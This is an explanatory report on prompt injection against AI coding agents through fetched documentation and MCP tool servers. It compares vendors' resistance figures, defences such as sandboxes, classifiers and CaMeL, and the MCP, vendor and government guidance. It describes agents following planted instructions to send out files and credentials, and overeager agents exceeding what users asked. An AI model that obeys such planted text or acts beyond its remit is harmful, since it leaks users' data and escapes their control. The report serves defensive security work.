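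OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, the kind that fetched documentation can carry (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same gap in an earlier model. The 97.13% is hard to compare with Anthropic's results without knowing the number of attempts and whether the attacker could adapt.

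These figures are already one release old. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and Google's Gemini 4 is newer than the model in Gray Swan's comparison. In *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor says its benchmark is the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the model is very resistant to the attacks in other benchmarks, but PromptArmor sells security products and has a reason to call its test the hardest.

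### Why a good score does not last

When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported that 2.0% of Gray Swan's attacks on it succeeded within 15 attempts. The card for Fable 5.1 gives a figure of 4.8% for Opus 5. The increase is probably due to changes in the test rather than the model, since the new card covers nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had withstood all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment. Seven months later, Gray Swan's trained attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts on Fable 5.1, a much newer model. The higher success rate is more likely due to a better attacker or harder scenarios than to a weaker model.

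The models' rankings also depend on the attacker. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most resistant model against the fixed attacks, but it did worse than Opus 5 and far worse than Sonnet 5 against the trained attacker.

Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security. It cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

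Bagmar and Saraf cite an experiment by Qu and colleagues in which openly stated malicious instructions never succeeded against well-defended coding agents, but the same harmful action succeeded in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases when the researchers put it into documentation that the agents reused. Most of the figures in system cards come from attacks that try to divert the agent from its task. An agent could resist nearly all of those attacks and still follow a harmful step in a guide it was supposed to follow.

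Training a model to resist planted instructions does not teach it which package is correct. A more capable model may still know the right name, as Opus did when the misspelling was obvious, but it learned that from reading about packages.

### Asking the user

A harness can ask the user to confirm before the agent acts. This works even if the page has fooled the model, which is why Docker added confirmation to its assistant. OpenAI uses a narrower version in ChatGPT. Its Safe Url mechanism looks for information that is about to leave the conversation, then asks the user to confirm or blocks the action, according to Lang (2026) in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*.

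The usual objection to permission prompts is approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because an attentive user would also approve almost every request if almost all of them were harmless.

How people's behaviour changes with experience is better evidence. In a February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to watch the agent and step in instead of approving each step. This probably works when the agent is visibly making a mistake, but users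 would see no reason to interrupt the installation of a plausible package.

Older research on browsers suggests that people don't ignore every warning. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only 33% of Firefox's. The browsers had different users and different designs, so the gap has more than one possible cause, but it suggests that a well-designed warning can change what people do.

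A better confirmation prompt from an agent would appear rarely and include facts the user lacks. "Install this package?" is almost useless to someone who has never heard of the package, while "This package is four days old and does not come from Microsoft" gives them a reason to say no. Prompts with such facts would also help when the documentation is wrong.

### Letting a classifier approve actions

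Anthropic has moved much of this work from the user to a second model. Auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently, because the probes check incoming text and the classifier checks outgoing actions.

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it explained that the mode's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the tool results, so text in a fetched page can't influence it directly. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 17% figure comes from a small sample of overeager agents, not agents under attack.

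The design is sensible against an instruction to send out a log file, because the user didn't ask for that. It is much weaker against a wrong package. If the user asked for an upload script and the agent tries to install something that sounds like an upload library, there is no obvious mismatch for the classifier to detect.

### Sandboxes, network limits and credentials

A sandbox restricts which files a program can reach and usually which addresses it can contact. The operating system or a container enforces these limits, so the model can't get past them by persuasion. In Kao and colleagues' experiment, OpenDevin followed the README's malicious instructions, but its sandbox stopped it from sending the file out.

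Sandboxes can also reduce approval fatigue, because users don't have to approve actions that can do little harm. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code.

The network limit is the hard part because a coding agent usually needs a package registry and a code host, and other people can publish on both. In Noma's test of Context7, the stolen credentials went to a code repository, so a rule that allowed the whole code host might not have stopped the theft. A stricter list blocks more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. By Bagmar and Saraf's rough count, more than 10,000 dependency files on GitHub specify the additional source that PyTorch, a popular AI library, uses for some of its packages. Agents that could reach only PyPI, the main Python package registry, would fail to set up many of those projects.

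Felendler and colleagues studied systems in which the model writes a whole program and runs it. They recommend running the program in a container, checking it beforehand, and checking its results afterwards. They trust the container only if its isolation is set up correctly. They also point out that many systems return a tool's error messages to the model word for word and let it rewrite the program in response. A malicious tool can therefore influence the next program from outside the container.

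Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them if the agent leaks them. A token that expires in an hour is useless to someone who looks through stolen data the next day, but it gives little protection against a program that uses it within seconds. The token's permissions therefore usually matter more than its lifetime. The safest arrangement is for a separate program to hold the credential and add it only to approved requests, so that the agent never has it.

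None of this makes the agent less likely to trust a bad page, and a wrong package will still be in the project when the developer ships it.

### CaMeL

The most ambitious defences redesign the agent so that the model that reads outside text can't decide what to do. Willison proposed a version with two models in 2023. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, mostly at Google and ETH Zurich, developed the idea further in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, is named after the capabilities that Hardy recommended for the confused deputy problem.

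For the request to save a script's output to Azure, a system like CaMeL could work as follows:

1. A planning model reads the developer's request and the list of tools, but no documentation. It writes a short program that searches the documentation, fetches an article, gets a package name and a code sample from it, installs the package, edits the script and runs it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program line by line. It fetches the article and labels it as coming from the documentation server.
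3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the article and returns the package name and the sample in a fixed format. If the article also asks for a log file, nothing happens, because no line of the program sends one.
4. Before the installation, the interpreter compares the label on the package name with the team's policy. The policy might allow names from Microsoft's own server but require the developer's approval for names from an open registry.
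5. The code sample keeps its label inside the script, so the policy can also forbid the agent to run that script where it could reach credentials.

The interpreter and the policy provide the protection, so it holds even if the article completely fools the second model. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore describe the security as provable, although it depends on how good the policy is. The planner also has to read the tool descriptions, so somebody must check them first to keep a poisoned description from reaching the one model that chooses actions.

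On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks such as handling email and paying bills, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. The loss of seven percentage points is small, given that no filter or training method can offer the same guarantee.

The loss would probably be larger for coding. The planner has to write its program before the documentation has been read, and the right next step often depends on what the documentation says. An article might explain that the storage account needs a different kind of login, which requires three steps the planner didn't foresee. Showing the article to the planner would solve this but remove the protection. The system could instead ask the developer whenever this happens, but Debenedetti and colleagues warn that too many questions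 would tire users.

CaMeL does not check whether the documentation is right. If the documentation names the wrong package and the policy allows names from that server, the interpreter will install that package. Debenedetti and colleagues exclude this kind of problem from their goals, along with summaries that are false because their source is.

### A narrower gap between reading and acting

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes a simpler design for a coding agent that uses documentation from strangers. In the safest version, the agent never reads the documentation. A second model, which has no tools, converts it into a formal list of functions, with strict limits such as a maximum of 30 characters for each name.

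Very few attacks would survive this conversion, but the agent would also lose the examples and explanations it often needs. The design works well for developers looking up a function's current name, but badly for migration guides. A wrong function name would pass through unchanged, though it would usually cause an error when the agent ran the code.

### The Rule of Two

Teams that can't rebuild their agents can still decide which powers to combine. In October 2025 Meta published its "Agents Rule of Two", which is a guideline for design and not something Meta tested in an experiment. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

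- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, Meta says a person or some other reliable check must approve what the agent does.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers changes such as deleting files, which can do harm even if no data leaves. Willison welcomed the rule but objected that an agent with only the first and third properties could still cause damage, and Meta changed the label on such combinations from "safe" to "lower risk".

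An ordinary coding agent that reads an open registry has all three properties. The developer could remove the private data by working in a container without credentials. They could have the agent only give advice and make the changes themselves, but they would lose most of the benefit. Or they could allow documentation only from vendors they trust, though the llms.txt files with unregistered package names show that such documentation isn't always safe.

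One session could read the documentation and write a summary for a fresh session with credentials to carry out. The second session would still have to treat the summary as untrusted, because it contains whatever the page got the first model to believe. In the Context Hub test, Opus kept the invented package out of the code but sometimes wrote it into CLAUDE.md, where the next session would have found it.

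### What each defence covers

| Defence | A planted instruction to do something unrelated | A page that names the wrong package | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter on incoming text | Stops many attempts, but not a persistent attacker | No help | False alarms |
| Marking | Some help | No help | Very little |
| Training | Strong against known attacks in the best models | Helps only if the model knows the right name | None for the user |
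| User confirmation | Works if the prompt shows the harmful part and the user reads it | Works if the user knows the right name | Interruptions and fatigue |
| Classifier on actions | Blocks many actions the user never asked for | Little help | Some blocked work |
| Sandbox and narrow credentials | Limits the damage | Protects the machine but not the product | Failed installations, set-up time |
| Separate planner and reader | Stops the page from adding actions | No help if the policy trusts the source | Failed tasks, about three times the tokens |
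| Checks on packages, sources and versions | Helps only if the attack installs something | Usually catches it | Warnings about unusual or old packages |

Developers often combine several of these defences and expect their miss rates to multiply. If a filter misses 10% of attacks and a classifier independently misses 10%, only 1% should get past both. That may be roughly true for planted instructions, since the two check different things. But neither has any information about packages, so both miss a wrong package name, and a third layer of the same kind would hardly change the result.

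Separating the planner from the reader protects authority, in the earlier sense of who may direct the agent, but does nothing for accuracy. Package checks help with accuracy but don't protect authority. The one Bagmar and Saraf built works equally well on attacks and honest mistakes, but it would not detect an agent sending out a log file.

Developers therefore need both kinds of defence, and at present they have to add the second themselves. None of the four harnesses that Bagmar and Saraf tested looked up names, sources or versions before installing.

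An insecure code sample gets past most of the defences in the table. It contains no instructions to the agent, installs nothing and does what the developer asked for, as in the experiment with altered samples for 85 programming tasks. Security testing and review have the best chance of catching it, and the team should be doing both whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

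## What the protocol, vendors and official guidance require

The MCP specification, vendors' security pages and government guidance all address who should add these defences and accept the extra time, tokens and interruptions to work that they involve. Each tends to leave much of this burden to someone other than the organisation that published it.

### Which clauses are binding

The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* uses "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations. The words have these meanings only in all capitals.

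The strictest-sounding rules, those on consent, are written with a lower-case "must" and are principles rather than binding requirements. Users "must explicitly consent" to all data access and operations, and hosts must get explicit consent before they invoke any tool. According to the specification, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A July 2026 draft of the same page kept this wording. About 63% of the host applications that Majeed and colleagues examined run enabled tools without asking, which goes against the principles but breaks no binding clause.

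The table lists these principles alongside the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and two other official pages, one on authorization and one on security practice.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sanitise tool outputs | Servers | Mandatory |
| Treat tool annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Clients | Mandatory |
| Show the exact command before a one-click installation of a local server | Clients | Mandatory |
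| Validate tool results before the model receives them | Clients | Recommended |
| Show the user what a call will send | Clients | Recommended |
| Let a person refuse tool calls | Applications | Recommended |
| Notify subscribed clients when the list of tools changes | Servers that offer notifications | Recommended |
| Get explicit consent before every tool call | Hosts | Principle |
| Use MCP's authorization system | Clients and servers | Optional |

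The duty to sanitise outputs is the specification's closest thing to a rule about poisoned documentation, but the page on tools does not define "sanitize". Removing every instruction from a setup guide would leave little of the guide. The duty also falls on the server, so a malicious operator can ignore it.

The specification only recommends the matching check on the client's side. The 12 frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested pass server text to the model without validating it, which the specification allows. That may help explain why the vendors rejected their reports.

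The mandatory rule covers only annotations, which are a display title and four yes-or-no hints, such as whether a tool only reads data or can also delete it. It does not cover the free-text description, a separate field that attackers use for tool poisoning. The specification calls the description "human-readable", although it is mainly input for the model. The November overview extends the warning to descriptions of a tool's behaviour in general, but only with a lower-case "should". Neither page defines a trusted server.

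A stricter rule for tool descriptions would be hard to write, because a model has to rely on a tool's description to use the tool. But the specification could require clients to display descriptions in full and report any changes, neither of which would depend on the model's judgement.

Consent to a tool call also comes too late to protect against a harmful tool description, because the model has already read it. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025), a security company's blog post, describes the result as "human-as-the-rubber-stamp". Invariant Labs' email test with Cursor supports this.

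### What changed up to July 2026

The Model Context Protocol added annotations in March 2025. By June 2025, it already listed duties to sanitise outputs and validate results, and the July 2026 revision keeps them. So the clauses most relevant to poisoned documentation hardly changed while researchers published most of the attacks described so far.

The revision of 28 July 2026 mainly aimed to make servers easier to run at scale. Its security changes, listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), concern authorization, and none deals with instructions in returned text. The focus on authorization probably reflects what developers were asking for. In the July announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers write that implementers spend most of their integration time on it.

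Two other changes may help a little. Servers are no longer allowed to vary their list of tools between connections, though they can still change it over time. The maintainers also deprecated "sampling", a feature that lets a server request output from the user's model, but it will keep working for at least a year.

The revision did not add labels for untrusted content. In a March blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers listed five proposals for new labels and related features. GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote one of them after finding gaps while using MCP in their own products. In spring 2026, the group working on the proposals had not yet decided whether to label tool responses as well as tools.

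Labels on responses would be much more useful for documentation than labels on tools, because they could identify who wrote each response. A label on Context7's search tool could only indicate that the results are mixed.

The maintainers object to relying on labels mainly because an untrusted server can lie. They advise developers to base safety guarantees on "deterministic controls" such as sandboxes and network limits. They are right about malicious servers, but a standard label would still help honest operators such as Upstash and Sentry mark text from outsiders.

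### What authentication proves

In outline, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) has a client get a token from a login service before using a private server. The client must name the server the token is for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other. Since July, if the login service identifies itself in its response, the client must also compare that identity with the one it recorded at the start. This prevents a hostile login service from collecting a code that a legitimate one issued.

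In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts six such refinements and notes that all apply established ideas. WorkOS (2026), which sells login systems, reports that many implementations still omit the server's name from token requests, although an older rule has required it since June 2025.

These checks mostly protect servers from the wrong callers and users from misdirected tokens. A client relies on the encrypted web connection to confirm that it has reached the right server. None of this shows that the text it receives is safe. ContextCrush would have worked with every July check in place, because the developer's agent was connected to the real Context7.

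Many documentation lookups do not use these checks. The specification makes authorization optional and advises against using its authorization system for local servers that communicate through STDIO. Microsoft's Learn server needs no login.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) suggests adding cryptographic signatures to MCP messages. A signature from the server would prove that nobody had altered the message after the server signed it, but Context7 would have signed the harmful rules too. A signature from the page's author would be more useful, because the copy of the Next.js documentation could have carried Vercel's signature only if it exactly matched something Vercel had signed. Even so, the companies whose llms.txt files named unregistered packages could have signed those files in good faith.

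### What a registry can establish

A registry can check whether a publisher controls the account or domain in a server's name. This would make it harder to use another company's name, as the publisher of postmark-mcp did on npm. It would not have found the flaw in the Amazon MQ server, because Amazon itself published it.

A check at registration also becomes outdated, for instance when a server moves to a different host under the same name, as some servers in Kraishan's census had.

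The NSA recommends using the MCP Registry service to enrol servers and make them available inside an organisation. This lets someone review each server before employees use it. The usefulness of the resulting list depends on the quality of that review and on whether anyone repeats it after an update.

### What vendors tell their users

Anthropic warns about the tools in its directory, Upstash warns about the documentation in Context7, and OpenAI gives advice on describing tools to the model. The warnings and advice are fair, but they leave the user or developer to work out which server or page to trust.

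As a server operator, HashiCorp takes a similar position. Its Vault product stores passwords and keys, and its *Security model for Vault MCP server* warns that a remote server's tools can change after approval and that a malicious server can override a trusted server's tools. The document's threat model, the list of dangers it tries to address, excludes weaknesses in the AI model itself. This is reasonable because HashiCorp cannot repair somebody else's model, but a customer still needs protection if the model follows a harmful description.

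MCP's maintainers likewise do not try to protect the client from a malicious local server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says such a server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". The maintainers expect anyone who runs a server with reduced permissions to enforce the isolation. Anthropic's reply to OX Security followed the same reasoning.

The maintainers are stricter about installation. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires clients with one-click installation to show the whole command, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for explicit approval. Because of a flaw, Amazon Q started servers from a project file without any click, so a literal reader could argue that a rule worded for one-click installation did not apply. The same page covers stolen credentials and compromised local servers at length but has no section on harmful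 instructions in the text that servers return.

Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a program that would fill part of this gap. The program sits between the agent and its servers and scans every response for planted instructions, leaked credentials and suspicious web addresses. It can block the response, clean it or just log it. It can also restrict which tools an agent may call, but its list of allowed tools is empty by default, and an empty list allows every tool. The scan has the same limits as the filters in the previous section.

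### What governments advise

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, including prompt injection, and that tools and outside data give attackers more ways in. Its example is a phishing email that causes an agent monitoring an inbox to download malware. A documentation page could cause a coding agent to do the same.

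The agencies recommend starting small and using agents only for low-risk tasks, according to a blog post by the UK's NCSC that New Business reprinted. Few software teams are likely to follow this strictly, since a coding agent that installs packages on a laptop with credentials is not doing low-risk work. Running the agent in the container from the earlier loss calculation would be much closer to the advice.

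In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added more specific recommendations, including minimal permissions, human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and validation of third-party tools.

The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) is the most relevant guidance for tool servers. It recommends never treating tool outputs "as implicitly trusted, even if they originate from previously vetted components". This is stricter than the MCP specification, which allows clients to rely on a trusted server's annotations. The NSA also recommends sandboxes, restricted outgoing connections, detailed logs and an inventory of every tool server in use.

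Some of this advice suits documentation badly. The NSA suggests scanning outputs for forbidden keywords, which would probably cause many false alarms on setup guides. It also prefers local servers where possible, mainly to prevent data leaks. This makes sense for private data, but with public documentation, a remote server normally receives only the query, while a local one runs code on the developer's machine. A developer who wants to try an unfamiliar documentation service is probably safer with the remote version if the query contains nothing confidential.

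The NSA's guidance also has weaker evidence than one of its headings implies. The security issues it calls "real-world" include an attack on WhatsApp messages that researchers carried out as a demonstration.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, lists threats including missing integrity checks, supply-chain failures, poorly designed trust boundaries and inadequate logging.

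The maintainers and the government agencies agree with the specification that a person should be able to stop an important action. The maintainers and the agencies also agree that an agent's access should be limited in ways that do not depend on the model. They pay much less attention to honest mistakes. The NSA's detailed advice on outputs covers hidden instructions, malformed data and leaks, but it does not include a check that a recommended package is the right one. A team could add such a check under the NSA's broad heading of "application specific policy enforcement".

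### Who should carry the risk

MCP's maintainers argue that the protocol only carries messages. It cannot detect what a host displays or what an agent does with a result, and they argue that a rule nobody can enforce may give users false confidence. The NSA accepts that much depends on implementation but also blames MCP's "flexible and underspecified design". The NSA has the better case for rules that anyone can easily test, such as requiring a client to display a tool's full description or report a change to it. The maintainers already require clients to show the full command before a one-click installation, so they evidently consider some display rules practical.

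Harness makers have more control than anyone else, because their software handles the user's request, the fetched page and the agent's next command. It can look up a package before the agent installs it, or require approval after the agent reads text from strangers. Harness makers can fairly reply that they don't know which package sources a company uses, and that users stop reading prompts that appear too often. According to the Model Context Protocol post, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes, while business users want more information about risks. The maintainers also report that most clients assume a user trusts any server they install. That is harder to defend, because a user who installs Context7 hasn't judged every library in it.

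The best defense of server operators is that they cannot control what happens to text after it leaves their servers. Sentry's reply to Tenet rested partly on this, and it is true of any documentation service. But an operator knows things about the text that a harness cannot easily determine, such as which account submitted it, when it last changed and whether anyone reviewed it. Passing this information on would take little work and would not require the operator to detect every attack.

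People who write documentation have the strongest case for being exempt from requirements. Many are volunteers who wrote for human readers and never agreed to supply instructions to software with access to someone else's credentials. The joint government guidance does not appear to be aimed at them. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy and operate agents. The argument is weaker for companies that publish llms.txt files, because they invite AI models to rely on the text.

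Users choose the servers, grant the permissions and benefit from the agent's work, and they can remove a credential without waiting for anyone else. It is therefore reasonable to hold them responsible for what an agent can reach, but less so for text they never saw or for a call they approved when the dialog hid the important part. A company with a security team can review servers and restrict outgoing connections, but a developer working alone usually has to accept the harness's default settings.

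These arguments support dividing the risk according to what each party knows and controls. Operators should identify the source of the text, harness makers should check the actions that follow, and users should limit the permissions. All three are still likely to miss a wrong package name on a genuine page, because there has been no attack and every component has worked as designed. The vendor that published the page can correct it most easily. If the vendor doesn't notice, the harness maker is in the next best position to catch the error, since one automatic lookup before installation can cover every library its users work with.
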